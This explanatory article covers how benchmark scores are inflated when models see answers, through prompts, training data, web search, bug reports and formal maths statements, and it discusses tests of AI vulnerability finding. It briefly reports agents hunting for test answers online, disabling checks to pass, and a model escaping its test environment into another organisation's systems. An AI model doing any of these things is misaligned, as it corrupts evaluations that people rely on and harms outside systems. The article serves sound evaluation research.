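# Answer keys in the prompt: how giving a language model the right answer inflates test scores, and what that means for less-studied cases

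## What a benchmark measures, and who is meant to see the answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give an AI model to measure what it can do. Most benchmarks for language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text) work much like a school exam. Someone writes the questions and an answer key, the model responds, and a grader compares each response with the key. The score is the share of correct responses. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and other people rely on them to decide whether to trust it with real work.

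A benchmark works only if the model has to produce the answer itself. If the model gets all or part of the answer beforehand, its score can rise, and nobody can tell from the score alone that this happened. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having the answer key.

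### From a score to a claim about ability

Most people care about a benchmark score as evidence of an underlying skill or body of knowledge, such as programming or medicine, rather than as a record of answers to particular questions. Testing specialists call what the benchmark is meant to measure the *construct*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to define the construct precisely before running a test, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. The guide also distinguishes construct validity (whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure) from external validity (whether the results hold outside test conditions).

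A test can lack construct validity while looking excellent in every other respect. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site, and whose highest-scoring models turn out to have trained on that site. The rankings are stable across runs and the benchmark passes every internal check. It would still be wrong to conclude that these models can code, because their scores differ according to how well they remember particular solutions. Adding more items of the same kind would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. The chapter adopts a causal standard, under which a test is valid for an ability if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Showing a model the answer key breaks that causal link, because scores then also depend on which models had the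 key.

### The parts of an item, and who sees them

A single question in a benchmark, with everything attached to it, is an item. UK AISI's *Datasets*, part of the manual for Inspect, the testing software of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, lists the fields that an item can have. The only compulsory one is the input, meaning the text that goes to the model. An item can also carry answer choices, files, a "target" for the grader, and notes of any kind. In plainer terms:

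| Part of the item | What it is | May the model see it? | May the grader see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The text the model must respond to | Yes | Yes |
| Answer choices | The options in a multiple-choice item | Yes | Yes |
| Supporting material | Documents, data or code to work from | Yes | If it helps |
| Reference answer | The response that counts as correct | No | Yes |
| Scoring rule | Exact match, hidden software tests, a list of criteria | Only harmless parts, such as the required format | Yes |
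| Notes | Source, difficulty, stored hints | Only if the design releases them | If it helps |

The *solver* is the model being tested, or the agent if the model works in a loop with tools. It sees its *context*, which consists of the instructions, the question, any documents and any tool results so far. The *grader*, which can be a person, a short program or another model, sees the solver's response and normally the reference answer too. The grader can properly have the key. In Inspect, the model being tested also grades model-graded items by default, according to UK AISI's *Tutorial*. The same model may therefore answer without the key in one call and grade with it in the next. This is not a leak as long as grading happens after the solver has answered and nothing from the grading call is passed back to the solver.

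Tools need care because, although the benchmark doesn't test a search engine or file reader itself, everything the tool returns enters the solver's context. In practice, the solver can see whatever its tools can reach, so a solution file in the agent's working folder gives away the answer just as a solution in the question would. The last participant, the test author, sees everything and has to write a question that doesn't reveal the answer.

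In practice, only two lines of configuration separate what the solver reads from the answer key. The Inspect manual's example for loading HumanEval, a well-known set of short programming problems, maps the column "prompt" to the input and the column "canonical_solution" to the target.

### What counts as a leak

A leak is information in the solver's context that the claimed ability was supposed to produce. Whether a piece of text is a leak therefore depends on what the tester wants to conclude from the score. Angulo and colleagues make the same point about contamination in general, arguing that prior access is a problem only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability.

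Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and the prompt includes a paragraph about Australian cities containing the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia." That sentence is necessary context if the tester claims to measure reading comprehension, but if the claim is about knowledge of geography, it leaks the whole answer, because the model has nothing left to recall.

Partial information has the same effect. The Inspect tutorial uses this question, with "Canberra" as the target and the hint "It is not Sydney or Melbourne and starts with C" stored in the notes. The software passes the hint on only if the model asks for help. This design suits a test of whether a model notices that it needs help and can use it. In a geography test, though, the hint is a *partial answer*, meaning information that removes part of the task without giving the full answer. It rules out the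 two cities people most often guess and supplies the first letter of the right one. The tutorial's scoring rule gives a correct answer the same mark with or without the hint, so a percentage from many such items would mix two rates that are better kept separate, the *unaided score* (the success rate without the extra information) and the *aided score* (the success rate with it).

Most abilities worth testing involve more steps than recalling a capital. The model has to get from a question *q* through intermediate results *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on to an answer *a*. A doctor, for example, goes from symptoms (*q*) to the relevant test result (*r*₁), then to a short list of diseases (*r*₂), and then to a diagnosis (*a*). If the context already contains *a*, the item measures little beyond copying. If it contains *r*₂, a correct response is evidence that the model can do the later steps, but not that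 it could have reached *r*₂ itself. If the context only rules out most of the alternatives to *r*₂, the item still measures that step, but in an easier form. Whether this help matters depends on which steps the tester's claim covers. A tester who claims only that a model can pick the right disease from a short list can include that list in the prompt.

### Other ways for the answer to get in

People also use "leak" more loosely, for any way the solver gets information it was supposed to work out. Three of these are easy to confuse with an answer in the prompt, and they need different fixes.

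*Training contamination* means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. The prompt may not contain the answer, since it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, an early demonstration of how strong the effect can be, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) deliberately contaminated small models. After further training on data that included the test sets, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 43% to 75% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. An uncontaminated model fifty times its size scored 64.5%.

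That was a deliberate experiment, but in November 2026 *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported contamination on a comparable scale in models that companies had released. The researchers tested four base models (models that have been through the main phase of training but not the later tuning that makes a chatbot) on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model some solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, in the original order, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, ignoring only differences in capitals and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, including a misspelt word in one problem, and 85% of OpenBookQA,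 a set of elementary science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated every score with the leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. These adjusted scores aren't estimates of unaided performance, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, drops from 100 to under 4, which is far too low to reflect its real programming ability. The adjustment also misses some leaked items, because the matching rule doesn't catch anything the model remembers only loosely. The change in ranking is still hard to dismiss, because ERNIE lost about 15 points more than DeepSeek, and the original gap between them was only about 7 points.

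*Search-time contamination* happens when a solver with web access finds a test's answers while taking the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset with the correct answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. The rate was close to 3.4% for all three agents on Humanity's Last Exam, around 1% on SimpleQA, and between 2% and 4% on GPQA. In some logs, an agent replaced its own calculated answer with the one it had found. Third parties had re-uploaded many of the copies from datasets that the owners kept behind a registration page.

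On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on the affected questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy on them dropped by about 15%. That lowers the score on the whole benchmark by half a point at most, which matters only when models' scores are very close. The count of affected questions is a minimum, because the detector looked for Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name and would have missed the same answers on a blog or in a paper. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page in these trials, so the 3% figure won't apply to every agent.

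Later work found much higher rates on older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions that exam-preparation sites have copied for years. For 60 of them, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. Yet Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leak can hardly have added more than two points. How often answers are exposed is a separate measurement from how much exposure raises the score, and one can be high while the other is low.

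A benchmark meant to test search can partly measure what a model already knows. *Glasseek* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without web access, answered up to 28% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are supposed to take long searching to find. Some of those answers may come from memorised test material, and some from *informed guessing*, where a model reaches a plausible answer from general knowledge without using the evidence it was meant to gather. The score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

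An agent can also look for the answer itself. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. They found agents that had looked up walkthroughs for hacking challenges and fetched newer versions of a program in which the bug was already fixed. Such cases were rare, at 0.3% and 0.1% of logs on the two benchmarks, though both figures are lower bounds. They distinguish this from *grader gaming*, where an agent exploits a fault in the scoring, for instance by switching off the checks its code would fail. Grader gaming gives the agent no information about the answer, so it isn't a leak. Angulo and colleagues describe a later and more drastic incident, in July 2026, in which models broke out of their test environment and into another organisation's systems during a test of hacking skill. The testers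 had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key.

NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, the background to Hamin and Edelman's study, considers for measurement purposes only whether a solution went against the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model meant to do or understood. An agent's score is equally uninformative whether it stumbles on the key or hunts for it, although hunting for it is a worrying trait for other reasons.

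An answer in the prompt differs from all of these because the solver does nothing to get it and needn't have seen it before. The test's author or software supplies it to every model on every run. Keeping the dataset private or cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this. To catch it, someone has to read what the solver reads, with the claim in mind, and notice that part of the work has already been done.

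### Two questions about a leaked score

Experimenters can more easily measure how much the leak has inflated such a score. They can run the same items with and without the leaked information, then subtract the unaided score from the aided one.

It is harder to tell from the score how a model will do on cases that have no key. People seldom need a model to answer questions whose answers are already known, except as practice. They hope to use it on *less-studied cases*, where the literature is thin and experts have no agreed answer that could be put in the prompt. A model's success on solved cases is evidence about the unsolved ones only to the extent that it reached its answers by a method that would also work without the key.

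## Full answers hidden in task text, error messages and problem statements

The people who write a test know the answers when they write its instructions, error messages and questions, so they can accidentally give the model a complete answer in any of these.

### A control condition that contained the answer

Canedo and Chethan (2026) describe an unusually clear case in *Self-Reflective APIs*, although they didn't set out to study leaks. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and it usually returns a short error message when it rejects a request. Canedo and Chethan wanted to know whether an AI agent recovers better when the API also returns the exact correction in a structured, machine-readable form.

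Their test service converts recipes. The agent sends in a recipe, the service checks it against strict rules, and after a rejection the agent can correct the recipe and try again, up to a limit of five. A model can't work out many of the rules from general knowledge, such as which brand of flour the service accepts as safe for people with coeliac disease. The researchers ran ten tasks under three conditions, which differed only in what the service returned after a rejection. In the generic condition, the agent learned only that its recipe had failed. In the plain-English condition, it got an explanation of each broken rule, for instance that coconut milk isn't traditional in French cuisine. In the structured condition, it got the same explanation plus the values to put in the next request.

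The important comparison is between the structured condition, where agents receive the answer as the treatment, and the plain-English condition, which is the control. The control is only useful if it doesn't contain the answer.

In the first version of the experiment, the plain-English messages named the required brand, the replacement ingredient or the exact amount. They therefore contained the same correction as the structured suggestions, and the two conditions scored about the same. Taken at face value, this result meant that structured suggestions add nothing, the opposite of the finished paper's conclusion.

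Canedo and Chethan rewrote the messages so that they contained only a diagnosis. Where a message had named the brand, it now read "a specific certified gluten-free flour brand is required". The gap still didn't widen as they expected, which led them to another leak. Each task had a field called "success_criteria", a note reminding the experimenter what a correct result looks like, and the script that ran the experiment copied it word for word into the model's prompt. One note read "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream", which is the entire solution to that task. Every condition used the same prompts, so even agents in the generic condition were given the solution. This mistake is easy to make because the same person writes the note and the checking rule with the same correct answer in mind, so an honest description of success tends to repeat the rule.

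These are the success rates after both repairs, with 30 attempts behind each percentage:

| Model | Generic error | Plain-English diagnosis | Diagnosis plus structured fix | p-value, last two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% | 0.0011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% | 0.0022 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 0.435 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two conditions worked equally well. For GPT-4o mini the gap is 19 successes against 15, and chance would produce one at least that large more than 40% of the time, so it isn't statistically significant. The calculation also treats the 30 attempts as independent, but they are three runs of each of ten tasks. The two small p-values are therefore probably somewhat too small, though gaps of 37 and 40 points would be hard to explain that way.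 Canedo and Chethan describe the earlier result only as a rough tie, so readers can't calculate from their paper how many points each leak added.

It is a little worrying that the researchers looked for a leak because the result was disappointing, and kept looking because the first repair was disappointing too. If the leaked text had favoured the structured condition, the experiment would have produced the gap they hoped for, and they would have had much less reason to reread the prompts. They have since written a script to run before each experiment. It takes the correct values from the checking code, adds some hand-picked paraphrases, searches every field shown to the model, and reports a failure if it finds a match. It would still miss a reworded hint that isn't on the list.

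A diagnosis can still reveal the answer after the literal correction is deleted. In one task, the recipe is a meringue containing baking powder, and the diagnosis says that a meringue shouldn't contain a chemical leavener. That implies the fix, and agents succeeded in all nine attempts under each condition, with and without the structured fix. In the flour task, where the diagnosis doesn't include the brand, they succeeded in one of nine attempts without the structured fix and all nine with it. Canedo and Chethan accept that the overall gap would have been wider with terser messages and narrower with more informative ones.

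They repeated the experiment with an invented billing service and got 47.8% for plain English and 100% for structured suggestions. They advise caution about the perfect score because they wrote the billing rules themselves and the structured field holds something "very close to the answer key". That caution seems right, since scoring 100% under those conditions mostly shows that a model can copy a value into the correct place.

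### File names in bug reports

Canedo and Chethan wrote the leaked text themselves, but much of the text in coding benchmarks comes from other people. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports, called issues, from open-source Python projects, and the model has to fix the code. Earlier researchers had found that models were better at naming the file that needed changing on this benchmark than on other tasks, possibly because they remembered the benchmark from training.

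Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tested that idea with a closer comparison, pairing 199 benchmark issues with 199 similar non-benchmark issues from the same projects. They gave the model the project's name and the issue text, and allowed it up to three guesses at which files the accepted repair had changed.

An issue that mentions the file contains the whole answer to that question. Before scoring any model, the researchers searched the issues for the path or name of a changed file. They found one in 63 of the 199 benchmark issues (31.7%) and 57 of the 199 control issues (28.6%). These are minimum figures because they counted only exact matches.

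It matters that the two rates are similar because the study compares two groups. If half the benchmark issues had named the file and hardly any control issues had, models would have done better on the benchmark just by reading the issue, and a researcher could easily have mistaken this for memory. Because the rates are only three points apart, this difference can account for at most about three points of any gap between the groups.

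Although the rates are similar, both groups' scores are higher than they would be if no issue named the file, so either one would overstate how well a model locates bugs. Equal leakage can also hide a real difference, because a model will get the item right when the file name is in the text, whether or not it remembers the benchmark. The success-criteria notes in the recipe experiment similarly raised the scores in every condition and brought them closer together.

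Yang and colleagues dealt with the problem by dropping every pair in which either issue named the file. This removed 98 pairs, almost half the sample. They dropped one more pair because both issues concerned the same bug, which left 100.

Screening made the sample smaller and also changed its makeup. The benchmark issues that passed averaged 172 words, against 328 for those that failed, presumably because long reports tend to include error output and code with file names. Sphinx, a documentation tool, supplied 22% of the pairs that passed and 8% of those that failed, while scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, supplied 6% and 19%. Any result from the cleaned sample therefore applies to shorter reports from a different mix of projects.

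On those 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 found a correct file for 71% of benchmark issues and 61% of control issues, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found one for 64% and 57%. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gaps run from −3 to +23 points and from −7 to +21, so it is unclear whether the benchmark advantage is real. Losing half the pairs widened the intervals.

The same researchers also examined nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. In four of them (AssistantBench, SciCode, the airline part of TAU-bench, and an earlier version of USACO), they confirmed that test material had ended up where it didn't belong, such as in prompts or worked examples. The count is rough because their category includes material that reached only the grader's inputs, and because the two people coding the evidence agreed on just four of the nine judgements about incidents before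 discussing their disagreements. The researchers didn't measure how much any of this changed scores.

### The case for leaving file names in

Real bug reports sometimes name files too, as do 28.6% of the control issues, which don't belong to any benchmark. A test that removed file names would be less like the actual work of fixing bugs, so including them seems fair when the claim is that an agent can fix bugs as people report them. Yang and colleagues treat file names as a common feature of such reports, not as evidence that someone compromised the benchmark.

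It works less well for other claims. A company might advertise that its agent can find the faulty file in an unfamiliar codebase, but on about three items in ten, the person who reported the bug had already named the file. The rate may also differ in other settings, because these are mature Python projects and SWE-bench Verified contains only issues that human reviewers selected for being well specified. A business whose customers have never seen the code should expect their bug reports to help less. Reporting one score for issues that name the file and another for those that don't would serve both kinds of reader.

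The argument from realism also holds only if the information has a source outside the test. The success-criteria notes had no such source, because they were written for the experimenter and no ordinary user would send them. In mathematics, someone who asks for the value of *x* doesn't usually include it in the question, but many formal benchmarks include it in the problem statement.

### "Find *x*" rewritten as "prove *x* = 5"

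A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Researchers who test AI models often use one called Lean because it can confirm that a proof is valid without a human reading it. Lean checks proofs of statements, so a problem like "find *x* such that 2*x* + 3 = 13" must first be turned into a statement. The easiest way is to write "prove that if 2*x* + 3 = 13, then *x* = 5", which puts the answer in the problem.

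Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *PutnamBench* that roughly 60% of the questions in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, ask for an answer as well as a proof. Earlier benchmarks such as miniF2F, a set of school and olympiad problems, wrote the answers to questions of this kind into the problem statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that finding the answer can be most of the difficulty.

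Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, cite a problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad in which contestants had to find all real numbers that satisfy an inequality. In the formal version that includes the answer, the solver assumes that √(3−*x*) − √(*x*+1) > 1/2 and has to prove that −1 ≤ *x* < 1 − √31/8. Without the answer, a person would have to square the inequality twice and solve a quadratic to find the odd-looking endpoint 1 − √31/8. The solver is given this endpoint and only needs to show that no solution lies at or beyond it.

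The rewriting weakened the problem in another way. The formal statement only requires proving that every solution lies in the interval, not that every number in the interval is a solution. The statement would still be true if the upper endpoint were 100.

Newer benchmarks avoid both defects by putting the answer on its own line. One problem in *CombiBench* (2025), a set of 100 counting and arrangement problems, in effect asks how many sequences of 13 zeros and ones contain exactly six zeros. In the Lean file, one line defines the solution, and a theorem below it states that the number of such sequences equals that solution. The tester can fill in 1716 on the solution line to test only proof-writing, or leave it blank so that the solver must supply the number before proving the theorem.

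When the answer is left blank for the solver to fill in, the grader needs the answer key more than before, because the solver can just restate the question. Asked for all the numbers that satisfy an inequality, a solver can reply "the set of all numbers that satisfy the inequality". The proof is then trivial, and Lean accepts it because it is true. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Theorem Proving*, caught such replies by accepting an answer only if a limited set of automatic simplifications could show that it equalled the reference answer. One model they tested, LeanSTaR, produced a valid proof with an unacceptable answer for 41% of their Putnam problems, and an acceptable answer for none.

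### Scores with and without the answer

Several researchers have tested models on the same problems with and without the answer in the statement. In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, the best result on miniF2F problems was 53.6% with the answer and 27.5% without it. On problems adapted from MATH500, a set of school and competition questions, the figures were 47.6% and 23.8%. On 324 Putnam problems, they were 1.5% (five problems) and 0.3% (one problem).

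Those were 2025 results from models that are now old. *Discover and Prove*, from April 2026, has newer ones and an additional condition that helps to explain them. Its authors used the same proving model, Goedel-Prover-V2, throughout. In the first condition the statement included the answer, and in the second the prover had to find the answer itself. In the third, a general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, worked out an answer in ordinary language and wrote it into the statement before the prover began. The table gives the number of problems solved:

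| Benchmark | Problems | Answer in the statement | Prover finds the answer | Another model finds it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 244 | 215 | 57 | 201 |
| PutnamBench | 660 | 43 | 23 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| FIMO (olympiad shortlist) | 149 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

All these totals include problems that originally asked only for a proof and so had no answer to hide. Such problems make up about half of PutnamBench and a fifth of miniF2F.

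Most of the fall from 215 to 57 on miniF2F probably has a cause other than the loss of the answer key. GPT-OSS-120B found the correct answer to every miniF2F problem that had one, so the answers can't be very hard to find. Liu, Yin and colleagues think the prover did so badly because it had never trained on problems with two blanks to fill. The comparison between 215 and 201 better shows how much the key helps a system that can both find an answer and prove it. The equivalent figures on PutnamBench are 43 and 36. These comparisons are still slightly uneven, because the researchers corrected about 15 faulty miniF2F statements while preparing the version without answers. On CombiBench and FIMO, the systems solved too few problems for the differences to mean much.

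The newest PutnamBench results are far higher. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) reports that an agent built on Claude Opus 5 proved all 672 problems in the current release, at an average cost of $4.72 each, and lists three other systems that also proved all 672. In 2024, GPT-4 proved one of 640. But all four perfect scores come from the version with the answer in the statement, and Lwin gives no score for the version without it. The April 2026 figures therefore seem to be the latest that cover both versions.

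A current system would probably also do well without the answers, since GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model, found 86% of the Putnam answers when it could check and revise its own work. But that is a guess based on an older model, and the perfect scores show only that these systems can prove answers they have been given.

Other developers have avoided testing whether their models can find the answers. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports CombiBench results only with the answers included, and its model solved 12 of the 77 problems it attempted. *VERITAS* (2026) leaves out the 45 CombiBench problems that have a blank for the answer and reports 17 of the remaining 55 solved. Both papers disclose these choices, which are reasonable for measuring proof-writing.

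Nobody can write the answer to an open problem into its statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems, includes the question of how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. When the benchmark came out in September 2026, mathematicians knew only that the number was 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark therefore has three statements, one for each number, and the solver has to prove or disprove them. At most one is true, and the wording gives no clue which.

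## Partial answers: being told where to look, what comes first, or when to stop

Test builders easily overlook partial answers because the solver still has real work to do and often fails at it. Some partial answers show the solver where to look, as the file names in SWE-bench's bug reports do. Others give it background knowledge or the correct earlier steps, so that it starts partway through, or feedback on whether its latest attempt is right, so that it knows when to stop.

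### Where to look: the argument over Claude Mythos Preview

A public argument in April 2026 was about how much it helps a model to be told where a software flaw is. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic reported that many of the flaws it found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Anthropic's main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Developers have since repaired both. The model found these flaws without being told where they were, by ranking a project's files by how likely they were to contain one and then searching them in that order.

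AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, responded within days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this ability was already cheap and widely available. He gave eight inexpensive models the single FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, along with some context. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model reconstructed the whole problem, another reconstructed most of it, and a third declared the code secure.

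Fort said that he had isolated the code, and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But soon afterward, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reported that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models, without mentioning in that sentence that the models had been given the relevant code.

The omission matters because most of the search was for the location. The FreeBSD kernel, which contains the flaw, has about 7.5 million lines of code, according to Fort's follow-up in *System Over Model*. The faulty file has 1,653 lines and the faulty function about 60. Choosing the file cuts the text to search by a factor of about 4,500, and choosing the function cuts it by a further factor of about 28.

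### The same models on repaired code

On 9 April an outside reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of Fort's models still reported a flaw when Brower gave it the repaired function. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times each on both the faulty and the repaired code. Every model found the flaw in every run on the faulty code. On the repaired code, they raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs. Three models raised one every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, never did.

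Those three models gave the same verdict on the faulty code and the sound code, so their success on the faulty code is very little evidence that they can tell the two apart. They picked out the dangerous operation and mostly got the arithmetic around it right, but couldn't tell when a programmer had made it safe. GPT-OSS-120b did better, but three runs without a false alarm are weak evidence, since a model that raised false alarms 60% of the time would still manage that about 6% of the time.

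Fort accepts that his prompts probably coaxed the models towards finding something. The two companies in this dispute disagree most about how far the prompts did so. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, says in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) that AISLE's prompts explained "how this vulnerability discovered by Mythos works". Fort describes the same prompts as architectural context.

The published prompts support Fort on FreeBSD and come closer to Semgrep's description on OpenBSD. The FreeBSD prompt describes the function's role, identifies which of its data arrive over the network, gives the value of a constant defined elsewhere, and leaves out roughly half of the function. It doesn't reveal that a flaw exists or what kind it is, but someone who didn't know the answer would have had trouble choosing those facts and cuts. The OpenBSD prompt directs the model to consider a specific behaviour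 that the flaw depends on. Even so, most of the eight models failed to reconstruct the flaw.

### Whole files against single functions

Semgrep measured more directly how much it helps to be told the location. It ran five models on each flaw, eight times with the whole file and eight times with only the faulty function. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding identified the right function and included at least part of the correct explanation.

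| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function alone | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| All five | 2 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

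These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run lists. Semgrep's summary totals differ by a run in a few places, and in its text it counts all eight of DeepSeek's FreeBSD runs on the function as failures. Either way, about 3 of 80 runs succeeded with the whole file, and between 50 and 60 succeeded with the function.

Part of that jump comes from the scoring. A model that sees only one function can hardly name the wrong one, so the explanation is the more informative part of the score. On OpenBSD, only 4 of the 40 responses to the isolated function included all three components of a complete explanation, and one of those four then concluded that the code was safe. On FreeBSD, none of the 40 earned Semgrep's top grade, which required the model to cite a particular constant or use it to work out the exact size of the problem. That constant is defined outside the function, but AISLE's prompt supplied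 its value. This is probably one reason AISLE's weaker models seemed to give fuller answers than Semgrep's stronger ones.

The scoring also gives whole-file runs no credit for naming the right function after reporting something else, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in seven of its eight attempts at FreeBSD. If such later mentions count, the whole-file total rises from 3 to 21 out of 80. A reviewer would have benefited from those extra findings, but only after checking the wrong ones reported with them.

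Semgrep's headline is that none of the five models finds the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". On FreeBSD, two of them succeeded in all 16 runs when given only the function. The headline is therefore true only if the function counts as an extremely revealing hint, which seems fair given the numbers. Semgrep's own prompt also leaked a little, because asking the models to "find the vulnerability in this file" told them that there was one.

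### Six flaws, with only the file supplied

Both companies sell products that this argument affects, so an academic study of the same question is useful. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six flaws publicly linked to Mythos. They gave three models the file or files containing each flaw and tools for reading the code, but no description of the flaw. Each model made three attempts at each flaw. A person then compared the findings with the published fixes.

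GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but its methods list the identifier of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result probably shouldn't count against Opus 4.7.

Four of the six successes were on the FreeBSD flaw, in nine attempts. The other five flaws together had two successes in 45 attempts, with none in nine for the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE's cleanest result, eight models out of eight, therefore comes from what looks like the easiest flaw of the set.

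The models seldom failed to report a flaw, submitting 53 candidates across 54 attempts. Most candidates were plausible problems in the right file, and the models usually settled on one of these too early. Some of the rejected candidates may be real. GPT-5.5 once found one of the six flaws in the set while looking for another in the same file, which the researchers rightly scored as a miss and reported separately. They didn't test any files without a known flaw, so the study can't show how often the models would have reported a flaw in sound code.

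### Whether a system can find the location itself

AISLE replies to its critics that nobody would use these models on a whole codebase at once. A well-designed system divides the code into small pieces and gathers context for each one before asking whether it is faulty. Fort argues that Anthropic's system does this too, and that testing a model on an isolated function therefore tests one stage of a realistic process.

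This is a good argument, and some of the best evidence for it comes from a third security company, Vidoc Security. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test in which the researchers chose the file and the model decided how to divide it. In the FreeBSD case, the model planned 42 chunks, and a separate run examined each one. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, whereas it had found nothing in eight runs when Semgrep gave it the same file undivided. GPT-5.4 failed all three times on OpenBSD even with the work divided, and neither model fully reproduced the flaws in two other programs.

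Fort also built a simple scanner, in which a model writes its own briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings several times. The briefing replaces the context that a person had written for the first test. The results on the FreeBSD flaw can now be set side by side, although the models and the scoring differ:

| Test | What the testers supplied | Runs that found the FreeBSD flaw |
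|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The function, with context | 8 of 8 |
| Semgrep | The function | 25 of 40 |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model divided | 6 of 6 |
| Fort, scanner | The file, with general instructions | 13 of 18 |
| David and Gervais | The file or files | 4 of 9 |
| Semgrep | The file | 2 of 40 |

A location supplied by a person clearly helps, but a system that works through the file methodically recovers much of that benefit. The scanner also raised only one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired file, compared with 12 in 18. However, that count seems to cover only false alarms about this particular flaw, not anything else the scanner reported in the same 1,653 lines.

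Critics reply that someone has to do this isolating across the whole codebase. A system that checks every function will mostly check sound code, so its usefulness depends on its false alarm rate, which tests on known faulty functions can't measure. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, an independent researcher who teaches a course on such systems, ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that run on a home computer. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings survived the scanner's own review. The researcher read all 30 and found only one real defect, which wasn't the famous flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 findings survived, and none of them was the famous flaw.

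An extra review stage, which checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, cut the 30 findings to 5 and the 21 to 4. It also kept the real flaw in all five trials when the researcher supplied that finding. This is encouraging, but the researcher designed the stage after learning which of the 30 findings were wrong, so it would be good to test it on code that nobody had checked beforehand.

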